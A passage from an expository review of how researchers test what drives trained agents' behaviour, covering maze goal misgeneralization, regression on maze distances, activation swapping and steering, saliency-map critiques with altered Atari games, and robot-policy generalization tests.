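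Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the objects also differed in how often the agent could see them. The game draws each image at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Replacing a line with a gem was a fat-hand intervention because it changed the object's visibility as well as its shape.

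If the two objects disappear independently, only the gem is visible in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of mazes, and only the line in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. An agent with no preference would go to the visible object in those mazes and choose at random in the other 50%, so it would pick the gem about 40 + 25 = 65% of the time. That is well above half but below the observed 89%, so visibility alone probably doesn't explain the result.

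To remove the problem, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler game with small mazes, pure colors and objects that never disappeared. This game also reduced the GPU time needed to train an agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

But when the line was green instead of red, many agents preferred it to the gem. Neither line was yellow, so an agent looking for yellow things should have treated the two alike, as should an agent looking for lines.

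The explanation they propose depends on how a computer stores color. Each image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green. On a black background, the objects look like this:

| Object | In the red grid | In the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
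| Green line | Nothing | Line |

During training, an agent could find the yellow line using either the red or the green grid. If it learned to use only the green grid, it can't see a red line, so it goes to the gem. An observer might conclude that it values color over shape, though it has never compared two colors. Given a green line instead, the same agent can see both objects and may choose the line for its shape.

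To test this, the researchers trained 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave each a choice between a green line and a red line. This choice indicates which grid an agent relies on. It explained 56% of the variation between agents in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56), which is substantial but less than the researchers had expected.

Another of their experiments fits the explanation poorly. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the target appeared only in the red grid. The agents then had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem. Both objects appeared in the red grid and only the line had the familiar shape, yet the agents split about evenly between the two. The researchers do not know why.

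### Retraining with another seed

Each of these experiments used 100 agents trained by the same procedure, differing only in the seed, which determined the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on. In the first of these, with a yellow gem and a red line on textured backgrounds, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and were just as competent.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence by episode length, because even an agent moving at random usually reaches an object eventually in such small mazes. The random agent took 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent. They also made their own baseline, in which an agent stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to a yellow line. They therefore counted an agent as having a full preference for an object if it reached that object first in 80% of episodes.

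They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and looked for unusual behavior. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random play when both objects were lines of a single pure color. Searching so many results will turn up some oddities by chance, and the researchers dismiss one of their finds, a set of circular preferences all close to 50%, as probably a statistical artifact. But chance in the test mazes can't explain a strong preference, because each agent faced 1,000 mazes per test, so the standard error of its score was at most 1.6 percentage points.

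An attribution therefore applies to one trained network, and not necessarily to the procedure that produced it. Testing that network in more mazes makes the answer more precise for that network only. To learn about the procedure, researchers have to train several networks with different seeds and report how the answers vary. Even then, they may miss rare cases. If one network in 512 behaves unusually, ten training runs have only about a 2% chance of producing one. How much the seed matters depends on the behavior. Langosco and colleagues report that goal misgeneralization was consistent across several seeds in each of their experiments.

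The feature that explains an agent's behavior can also change as a single network trains. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find cheese that was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. At first, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. Researchers would have attributed its path mainly to the corner if they had tested it midway through training, but to the cheese if they had tested it at the end.

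Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, compared training histories on a larger scale. They trained 298 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession, and tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. For each of the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, they scored every object based on the agent's choices. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for about 90% of the pairs that weren't used to calculate them. The average score of all objects that share a feature, such as all crosses, approximates that feature's main effect.

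In these mazes, shape mattered more than color, which is the opposite of the earlier interpretation of the gem experiment. One possible reason is that the training objects were black, red or blue, so none of them combined two color grids as yellow does. The finding comes from only 12 agents, one for each combination of color and shape.

Agents trained on two goals in succession kept some of their preference for the first goal's features, even when the second goal didn't share them. Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. Fitted only to agents trained on one goal, the model could also predict the preferences of agents trained on two. They trained each agent with a single seed, arguing that the many similar histories partly make up for this. That is reasonable for averages over many agents, but when two individual agents differ, the experiment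 cannot separate the effects of training history and seed.

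## A maze agent whose choices were predicted from maze measurements

Brown and Young could pair any color with any shape, so neither feature predicted the other. The features of generated levels are often harder to separate, so researchers may have to measure them as they occur and fit a statistical model. One of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues trained in Procgen shows how much this approach can establish.

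The agent, drawn as a mouse, sees the whole maze and starts at the bottom left. It earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right 5-by-5 region during training. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it, sometimes went to the top-right corner, and sometimes reached neither. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) used measurements of a maze to try to predict whether the agent would get the cheese.

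### The decision square

These mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. The agent's path to the cheese and its path to the corner start the same and split at a single square, which the researchers call the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and we can't tell from the agent's route which of the two it was heading for.

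Mini and colleagues picked 10,000 seeds at random, ran the agent once in each maze and recorded whether it reached the cheese. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in its training region, which left 5,239.

They then took eleven measurements of each maze. Ten were distances between the cheese, the decision square and the corner, with the corner defined either as one square or as the 5-by-5 region. They measured each distance both in a straight line and in steps along the path. The eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom left of the game's grid.

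To turn measurements into predictions, they used logistic regression:

P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measurement and each b is a coefficient. The fitting program chooses the coefficients to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. A negative coefficient means the agent is less likely to get the cheese as that measurement grows, if the other measurements stay the same. The researchers also penalized large coefficients, which pushes those that contribute little toward zero. They fitted the formula to 80% of the mazes, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with different random splits.

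The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. Used alone, six of the eleven measurements predicted the outcome more accurately, with accuracies from 73.2% to 77.5%. All six were distances from the cheese to something else, and the agent reached the cheese less often when these distances were larger.

Three distances together predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy:

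- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

This reduces the error rate from 28.6% to 17.6%. Even a complete description of the maze would not predict every outcome, because the agent chooses its actions partly at random and ran only once in each maze. The remaining errors are therefore not all evidence of missing features.

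### Distances that rise and fall together

Accurate predictions do not show that each distance influences the agent. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese are collinear, meaning strongly correlated (0.886), because cheese that is far away in a straight line is usually many steps away too.

If two distances x₁ and x₂ were always equal, the formulas z = −2x₁, z = −x₁ − x₂ and z = −3x₁ + x₂ would give identical predictions. But increasing x₂ alone has no effect on z in the first formula, lowers it in the second and raises it in the third. When the correlation is high but not perfect, only mazes where the two distances differ can distinguish such formulas, and chance results in those mazes can change the coefficients substantially.

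The variance inflation factor measures how serious this is:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of one measurement's variation that the other measurements can predict. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.886 have an R² of 0.785 and a VIF of about 4.65, so the variance of each coefficient is about 4.65 times what it would be if the measurements were uncorrelated. Mini and colleagues treat a VIF above 4 as a warning. Among the six predictive measurements, the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner square and to the corner region each had a VIF of about 108, because they are almost the same measurement.

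Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first described the agent in a forum post with the same title as the paper. Their regression in that post used four distances, and one coefficient had an unexpected sign. The agent seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. A reader warned that collinearity among the measurements can make even the sign of a coefficient misleading. In *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023) then tested how much the coefficients depended on which other measurements were in the formula.

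| Measurement | Three distances | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | −1.405 | −2.181 | −2.652 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | −0.577 | −1.211 | −0.911 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | −0.515 | −0.419 |
| Cheese to corner, steps | | 1.099 | 0.038 |
| Decision square to corner region, straight line | | | 1.239 |
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.5% |

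The number of steps from the cheese to the corner has a negative coefficient by itself. Including the first three distances changes the coefficient to 1.099, and adding a fifth distance reduces it almost to zero. Grietzer and Turner concluded that the last two measurements were statistical artifacts.

The shape of the mazes suggests another explanation. Without loops, the path from the cheese to the corner always runs through the decision square, so:

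steps(cheese, corner) = steps(decision square, cheese) + steps(decision square, corner)

The three-distance formula already contains the first term on the right, so adding the total has the same effect as adding the last term, the number of steps from the decision square to the corner. A positive coefficient would mean the agent is more likely to choose the cheese when the corner is farther away, as one might expect of an agent drawn to both. The fifth distance measures nearly the same thing in a straight line, which would explain why the coefficient shifts to it. The regression can't show that this influence is real, but the change of sign doesn't rule it out.

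### Checking the three distances

Grietzer and Turner repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the mazes and on 200 random subsets of the measurements. The coefficients for the two distances from the decision square to the cheese stayed negative throughout. The coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign in a few subsets, and the coefficients for the other measurements changed sign much more often.

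They also dropped one distance at a time. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 75.9% without the distance from the cheese to the corner, but only to 81.9% without the number of steps to the cheese and 81.7% without the straight-line distance to the cheese. When they dropped both distances to the cheese, accuracy fell to 77.3%. Either of these two distances can largely replace the other, so a small loss when one is missing doesn't mean that the agent ignores it.

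In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese made no difference. The researchers cared most about this distance. An agent that just prefers earlier rewards should respond only to the number of steps, since only steps delay the reward. If straight-line distance also matters, the agent is responding to how close the cheese looks, even when walls make the route long. Turner had predicted that straight-line distance would matter, based on shard theory, which describes a trained agent as a collection of influences that different situations activate, instead of a single goal.

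Mini and colleagues ran the regression on 13 agents, including this one, using about 550 mazes for each. The agents had trained with the cheese in regions ranging from 3-by-3 to 15-by-15. The coefficients for the steps to the cheese and for the distance from the cheese to the corner were negative for all 13 agents. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese was zero for three agents and positive for one.

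Editing mazes by hand gave more direct evidence. When Grietzer and Turner lengthened the path to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the agent reliably became less likely to make its first move toward the cheese. They looked at the first move because a partly random agent has more chances to get lost on a longer path. If it had a 1% chance of getting permanently lost at each step, it would complete a 10-step path 90% of the time and a 40-step path only 67% of the time, even if its tendency to pursue the cheese were the same on both. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance to the cheese were harder to make, and their results were mixed.

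Grietzer and Turner call their analysis "extensive but non-rigorous" and report that a statistician knew of no easy rigorous method for their case. They were confident that the number of steps to the cheese and the distance from the cheese to the corner influence the agent, but only weakly confident that the straight-line distance to the cheese does. The later paper makes the less cautious claim that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. The second batch and the results from the other agents support the earlier, more cautious position.

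### Why the distances are hard to randomize

If the researchers could have set each distance independently at random, the distances would have been correlated only by chance, and most of the ambiguity about which one influenced the agent's choices would have disappeared. Randomizing would also have protected them against confounding by features they had not measured, such as maze size. Cheese can be close to the corner in a maze of any size but far from it only in a large maze, so part of the apparent effect of that distance might be an effect of size.

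But the distances constrain one another. A path can't have fewer steps than the straight-line distance between its ends. The cheese, the decision square and the corner form a triangle, so any two of the distances between them limit the third. Because each maze has no loops, moving a wall to lengthen one path can also reroute others or move the decision square, which makes it a fat-hand intervention.

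A partial solution would be to generate many more mazes than needed and keep a subset in which the distances are nearly uncorrelated. Mazes are quick to generate, so this is practical wherever the geometry allows the required combinations of distances. It would make the effects of the measured distances easier to tell apart, but unmeasured distances could still confound the results.

Another option is to remove the walls, which lets an experimenter put the cheese anywhere. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) describes experiments of this kind with the same network. Adding cheese changed the agent's preferred moves nearby but hardly affected them far away. The cheese's effect on the network's later layers had mostly faded once the agent was about four squares away diagonally.

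An empty maze could help separate the effects of step distance and straight-line distance. Cheese four squares up and four across is eight steps away, the same as cheese eight squares straight ahead, but its straight-line distance is 5.7 squares rather than 8. The internal measurements don't provide this comparison because they followed a single diagonal, along which both distances grow together. However, an empty maze is unlike anything the agent saw in training, so its behavior there may not carry over to ordinary mazes.

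### Swapping the cheese signal

Mini and colleagues also looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. The network processes the image in layers, each of which produces a stack of number grids called channels. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. The researchers moved the cheese, inspected these channels, and found eleven in which high values marked its position.

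To find out whether these channels affect the agent's choices, they ran the network on a second maze and recorded the values in the eleven channels. They then ran it on the first maze, replaced the values in those channels with the recorded ones, and let the network finish its calculation. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's choices, even if the walls differ, and values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved.

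The researchers tried this at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The swap changed the agent's most probable action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information about the maze. Even a perfect cheese signal would not change the action every time, because the same first move often leads toward both the old and new positions.

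The effect was weaker when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the second maze had its cheese in a random place and by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place. Swapping eleven other channels chosen at random changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's position made no clear difference for those channels. Turner and colleagues had expected a larger contrast for the cheese channels. Averaging over the whole maze may have diluted it, since the cheese's position has little effect on the next move at many squares.

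The researchers could also steer the agent directly, a technique that others have since applied to language models. In mazes without cheese, they raised a single number in one channel, and the agent often headed for the corresponding place in the maze. They measured success by the typical probability of each correct move along the path there. This score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese in the same places worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

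The swap provides causal evidence that the regression could not. Cheese position varied along with maze size and walls in the regression, but the swap keeps the agent in the same maze and changes only the contents of eleven channels, so those channels must have caused any change in its move. In the examples Mini and colleagues illustrate, the agent pursued a swapped-in position near the corner and ignored one far from it. This agrees with the regression, where the cheese's distance from the corner was the most important predictor.

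But moving the cheese signal changes all three distances at once, so the swap doesn't show whether the agent responds to distance in steps, straight-line distance or both. It also doesn't show how the network weighs the cheese against the corner.

A later examination of the same network found a channel near its output that pushes the agent to go up. When the cheese was in its training region, high activity in this channel almost always meant that the path to the cheese led up. With the cheese elsewhere, the channel was often active because the path to the corner led up instead, and the agent usually went up anyway. Switching the channel off in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised the share in which the agent found it from 40% to 52%. The agent's habit of heading for the corner therefore depends partly on this channel, but nobody has explained why the channel responds to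 the corner.

### Agents with several targets

Swapping works best when a few channels in the network represent only the feature of interest. In Heist, another Procgen game, an agent collects up to three colored keys in a fixed order and then a gem. Researchers who trained a smaller network on this game found that the same channels responded to all of these targets, at different strengths.

They could still redirect the agent. In a maze without locks, it normally took the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every number in one layer, it took the green key first 94% of the time. But an edit this large can push the network outside its normal range of activity, so the result doesn't prove that the agent ordinarily chooses between keys in this way.

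*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a failed search for a goal signal in a more complex game, Craftax, where an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters to survive. The researcher trained linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a piece of information from a network's activity, to identify the agent's current goal. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the agent's observations. For example, an agent that has no food and is standing next to a cow is probably about to hunt, and a probe can predict this without detecting any goal inside the network. Editing the network's activity along the directions the probes had found did not change what the agent pursued.

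The same caution applies to probes for the cheese. In the empty mazes, they could detect from nearly every layer whether cheese was present, even when it was too far away to affect the agent's behavior.

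## Atari agents tested on altered games

Saliency maps highlight the parts of a screen that most affect a network's output, whereas probes are used to detect information inside the network. Researchers have made saliency maps for many agents that play from images, including CoinRun agents, and have often used them to explain the agents' behavior.

### How saliency maps work

To make one common kind of map, a researcher takes a single frame, blurs a small patch of it and runs the network on both versions. The patch's saliency is the size of the difference between the two outputs:

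saliency(patch) = ‖f(frame) − f(frame with the patch blurred)‖

Here f is the list of numbers the network uses to choose its action. The researcher repeats this for patches all over the screen and colors each one according to the result. For an actor-critic agent, the same procedure can produce separate maps for the actor and the critic.

Other methods calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output, or paint over whole objects with the background color. Some networks have an attention mechanism that weights some parts of the image more than others, and researchers can display those weights directly.

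Blurring a patch is an intervention, so a bright patch on the saliency map is causal evidence that those pixels affect the agent's output in that frame. But explanations of behavior usually concern objects and strategies over many frames, and inferring these from the maps takes guesswork.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers check these guesses. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. In every claim, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behavior. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence, which in one case consisted of more saliency maps.

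Some of the claims were also hard to test. One was that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could show that it had not. Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim name the salient objects, what the agent has learned about them, and what it does as a result. An experimenter can then change the objects and test the other two parts of the claim.

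### Editing the game instead of the picture

To run such checks, the researchers used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter set any part of a game's state. The game then draws the altered screen itself.

The researchers began with Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, which lets the ball reach the top layers. In one frame, the saliency map was bright around the tunnel, suggesting that the agent had learned to aim at it. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. But when they slid the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Because the paddle had been on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return.

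The brightness therefore depended on where the tunnel was, which undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. The experiment doesn't settle whether it does, because the researchers measured the map after each edit but not where the agent sent the ball.

Their next test did measure performance. In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score as a kind of clock, with a memorized move for each number. The researchers changed the displayed score in four ways:

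- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number from 0 to 200 for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

All four edits changed how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and some were more harmful than others. Yet the score remained about as salient as in the unedited game. Over the first 1,000 steps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, depending on the edit, and only one correlation was statistically significant. The saliency maps correctly indicated that the score affected the agent, but they did not distinguish the more harmful edits from the less harmful ones.

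The researchers also had the impression that Amidar's enemies became more salient as they approached the player. Consistent with this impression, one of the five enemies showed a modest negative correlation between distance and saliency (−0.275) in 1,000 recorded frames. When the researchers changed that enemy's distance themselves, the correlation was −0.028. Across all five enemies, the correlations under these interventions ranged from −0.063 to 0.039.

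Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but not for explaining it. A saliency map, like a language agent's written reasoning, can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it requires changing the environment.

### Three kinds of edit

The researchers classify edits by what they change besides the pixels.

| Edit | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
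|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Blurring a patch of the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Same | Mirroring the whole scene |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Moving the player somewhere else |

Most saliency methods distort the input. This can produce images that the game would never draw, and a network may respond to them differently than to ordinary ones.

Whether an edit preserves the semantics depends on the concept the experimenter is testing. Mirroring a Breakout screen keeps the ball heading for the tunnel but moves the tunnel from the right side to the left. If an agent has learned something about the right side of the screen, mirroring is a fat-hand intervention, because it also changes something the experimenter meant to hold fixed.

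### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to score 21 points wins. The game's built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball, and an agent can learn to rely on the paddle instead of the ball.

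A saliency map can't reveal this. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) point out that maps of a trained Pong agent highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent were tracking the ball.

To separate the effect of the opponent's paddle from that of the ball, they froze the paddle. The source code of the original Atari games isn't public, so their program, HackAtari, changes numbers in the console's memory while a game is running. Two memory cells hold the opponent's height, but the game overwrites one of them at the next step, so the program changes the other. While the ball is moving toward the agent, the program keeps restoring the opponent's previous height, so the opponent stands still until the agent returns the ball, then moves normally. The edit doesn't change the ball itself.

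Delfosse, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents trained with six algorithms on this version. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21, and an agent moving at random gets about −20.6. With the paddle frozen, agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, fell from 18 to −15, and those trained with DQN, an older one, fell from 19 to −15. But agents trained with IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6, so not all agents that learn to play Pong are this sensitive to the paddle.

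### Human players as a control

An agent's score can also fall because the altered game is harder. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) therefore chose mostly edits that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, and recruited people to check. Each person practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. The researchers analyzed the results of 128 people across 15 games.

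People improved on 13 of the 15 games, and dramatically on 11. IMPALA held up best overall among the deep agents, but its performance still fell by more than half on 10 games. The table gives average scores before and after some of the edits.

| Game and edit | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, traffic stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, enemies removed | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
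| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing, player red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Pong, opponent frozen | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

The human control is more convincing for some games than for others. To compare games with different scoring, the researchers calculated:

performance change = [(M_new − R_new) − (M_old − R_old)] / |M_old − R_old|

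M is the player's score and R is the score of random play in the same version of the game. In Pong, people started only 5.4 points above random play, so their 3-point improvement counts as a gain of 55%. IMPALA started almost 30 points above random play, so its 3-point decline counts as a loss of 10%. People who lose nearly every point in both versions provide little evidence about which version is easier. In Boxing, people scored below random play in both versions.

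People also always played the altered version second, after practicing on the original, and they could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' networks were frozen. Some of the human improvement may therefore come from practice. A comparison group that kept playing the original game would have shown whether it did. Practice is unlikely to explain the fivefold increase in Kangaroo, but it could easily explain small gains like the one in Breakout.

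### Training agents on the altered game

Training new agents on an altered game can also show whether it is harder. Delfosse and colleagues (2024) did this with PPO, using a shorter training run than in the 2025 study.

| Game and edit | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the edit | Trained and tested on the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent frozen | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
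| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Kangaroo, enemies removed | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, barrels removed | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

For Pong, this is much better evidence than the human scores. Agents that had never seen the opponent follow the incoming ball still won easily, so the rest of the screen contains enough information to win. In Ms. Pac-Man, people did worse in the new maze, and the researchers suspected fatigue. New agents learned the new maze about as well as the original, so it is probably not much harder.

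The new agents scored nothing in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong. In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey and also earns points by punching the monkeys that attack her. Without monkeys, the remaining points are farther away, and an agent that explores by trial and error may never find them, though people can guess that they should climb. An agent trained on the original game to stay put and punch monkeys would score nothing in the altered game even if it pressed the same buttons as before. Its fall from 13,525 to 0 shows how it had been earning its points, but not that it had been using the monkeys as a cue for something else.

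In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so experimenters can edit the rules in the source code instead of searching the console's memory. This allows edits that HackAtari couldn't make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. On 15 games, PPO agents again did worse under most edits, including simplifications. But the researchers warn that some edits change a game's objective, its difficulty or the best way to play it, which makes a fall in score ambiguous. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately.

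Their games also run on graphics processors, so an agent can complete 100 million training steps from pixels in under an hour. That is fast enough for researchers to train a comparison agent for every edit, as Delfosse and colleagues (2024) did for Pong.

### Unfamiliar screens

If an agent's performance falls after a feature is removed, that does not imply the agent relied on the feature, even when the altered game is no harder. The edited screen may be unlike anything in training, and a network can respond erratically to unfamiliar input whatever it normally relies on. In Space Invaders, for example, moving the player's shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, while people did slightly better than before.

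The human control shows that the altered game is playable, but it does not resolve this objection, because people's ability to cope with an odd screen is not evidence of why a network fails on it.

Agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels provide a better test of whether unfamiliar colors cause the failures. Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested several, including one that receives only a mask marking where the objects are. The mask contains no color, so recoloring the game doesn't change this agent's input. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it scored 33 both in the original game and when all the cars were black. When the cars stopped moving, it scored 0, which unfamiliar colors can't explain.

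But stationary traffic is unfamiliar to an agent that has only seen moving cars. The reply rules out unfamiliar colors as an explanation, but not unfamiliar positions or movements.

In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance agents lose when objects appear in unfamiliar positions. They shifted the whole game slightly within the frame, trimming only empty border, so every object kept its place relative to the others. An agent that plays from pixels lost 88% of its performance. Two agents that receive a list of objects with their screen coordinates lost 50% and 44%.

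They then trained agents that receive each object's position relative to the player. If pᵢ is an object's position and p₀ the player's, a shift of the whole scene by b cancels out:

(pᵢ + b) − (p₀ + b) = pᵢ − p₀

The agents' input is therefore identical before and after the shift, and their performance changed by 5% or less. In the other agents, a shift that removed nothing from the game caused a loss as large as many of those in the HackAtari experiments. An edit that moves objects as a side effect could cause a similar loss, which an experimenter might mistakenly attribute to whatever the edit was meant to remove.

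Relative positions also helped with HackAtari's edits. One type of agent lost 30% of its performance with screen coordinates but only 4% with relative ones. This suggests that unfamiliar coordinates caused part of the original loss, although the two versions trained separately and may have learned different strategies. The pixel agent lost only 7% in the same tests, far less than the pixel agents in the 2025 study. Such averages evidently depend heavily on which games and edits researchers choose and how they calculate the loss.

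### What a better test of the paddle would measure

An experimenter can't entirely avoid unfamiliar input. In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle nearly always follows the ball, so any test that separates their effects has to show the agent a combination it has rarely seen, as the mismatched mazes did in the T-maze experiment.

Freezing the opponent's paddle is a mild edit, because the paddle's height and the ball's path are each ordinary and only their combination is new. This combination would not affect an agent that ignored the opponent, so the fall in score from 18 to −15 is good evidence that something about the opponent's paddle influences the agent. It is weaker evidence that the agent uses the paddle to locate the ball, since an agent merely disrupted by a motionless opponent would also lose.

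The direction of the agent's mistakes could distinguish these explanations, as it distinguished floor-following from random turning in the T-maze. If a Pong agent uses the opponent's height to locate the ball, its paddle's position should depend on where the opponent stopped. An experimenter could hold the opponent a fixed distance above the ball and check whether the agent misses by a corresponding amount. Scores alone can't show this, because the agent loses one point whether its paddle is too high or too low.

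Comparing edits of similar size can also help identify which feature caused a behavioral shift. In one experiment from *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers recolored either Breakout's bricks or the score display and the wall above them, choosing the areas so that each edit changed a similar number of pixels. They tested ten agents per algorithm after every million training steps and related the results to the agents' attention patterns. If unfamiliar pixels alone explain a drop in performance, the two edits should lower it by about the same amount. If recoloring the bricks lowers it much more, the bricks themselves probably matter to the agent.

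## Robot policies when several features change at once

An experimenter can change only the color of the bricks in Breakout, but moving a robot arm to another room changes many features at once. The camera angle shifts slightly, the lighting and tabletop are different, there are unfamiliar objects nearby, the target object is in a new place, and people word their requests differently. If the robot then fails more often, its failure rate alone can't show which of these changes is responsible.

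Most policies for such robots learn by imitating the movements in recorded demonstrations. Many are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Researchers usually test them by changing one feature at a time, but occasionally change two or more together.

### Early tests

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested a real robot on picking up one of six named objects from a countertop. Its policy had trained on more than 115,000 human demonstrations of this and other skills.

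| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New distracting objects | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera angle | 45.8% |

Each change had two or three versions, with 12 trials per version. Chance could explain the differences among the first four rows, but probably not the much larger drops in the last two. The real-robot experiments took 1,440 trials, including comparisons between training methods.

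The policy coped when patterned paper covered the background but not when the same paper covered the table, so an unfamiliar pattern alone does not explain the failures.

The ranking also reflects the training data. The camera angle never varied in the demonstrations, whereas the backgrounds varied a lot. In the researchers' simulator, where the training data differed, new backgrounds were harder than new lighting or distracting objects. Increasing the number of simulated training environments from 5 to 100 reduced the largest drop from 40 points to less than 10.

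*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh et al., 2024) tested five policies on 20 simulated tasks while varying 14 features, with 25 episodes for each workable combination of task and feature. Changing one feature reduced success by 30–50%, and changing all of them together reduced it by at least 75%. Distracting objects and changes to the target's color or the lighting reduced success the most. Changing the camera angle hardly affected two of the policies, which convert their camera images into a three-dimensional model of the scene before choosing a movement.

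PerAct, one of these two, succeeded 34.5% of the time in the original scenes and 6.4% with everything changed. Training it with all the changes present raised its success in the altered scenes by 21.1 points. Most of its loss therefore came from unfamiliarity with the changes, and the remaining 7 points may be due to the altered tasks being harder.

### Current benchmarks

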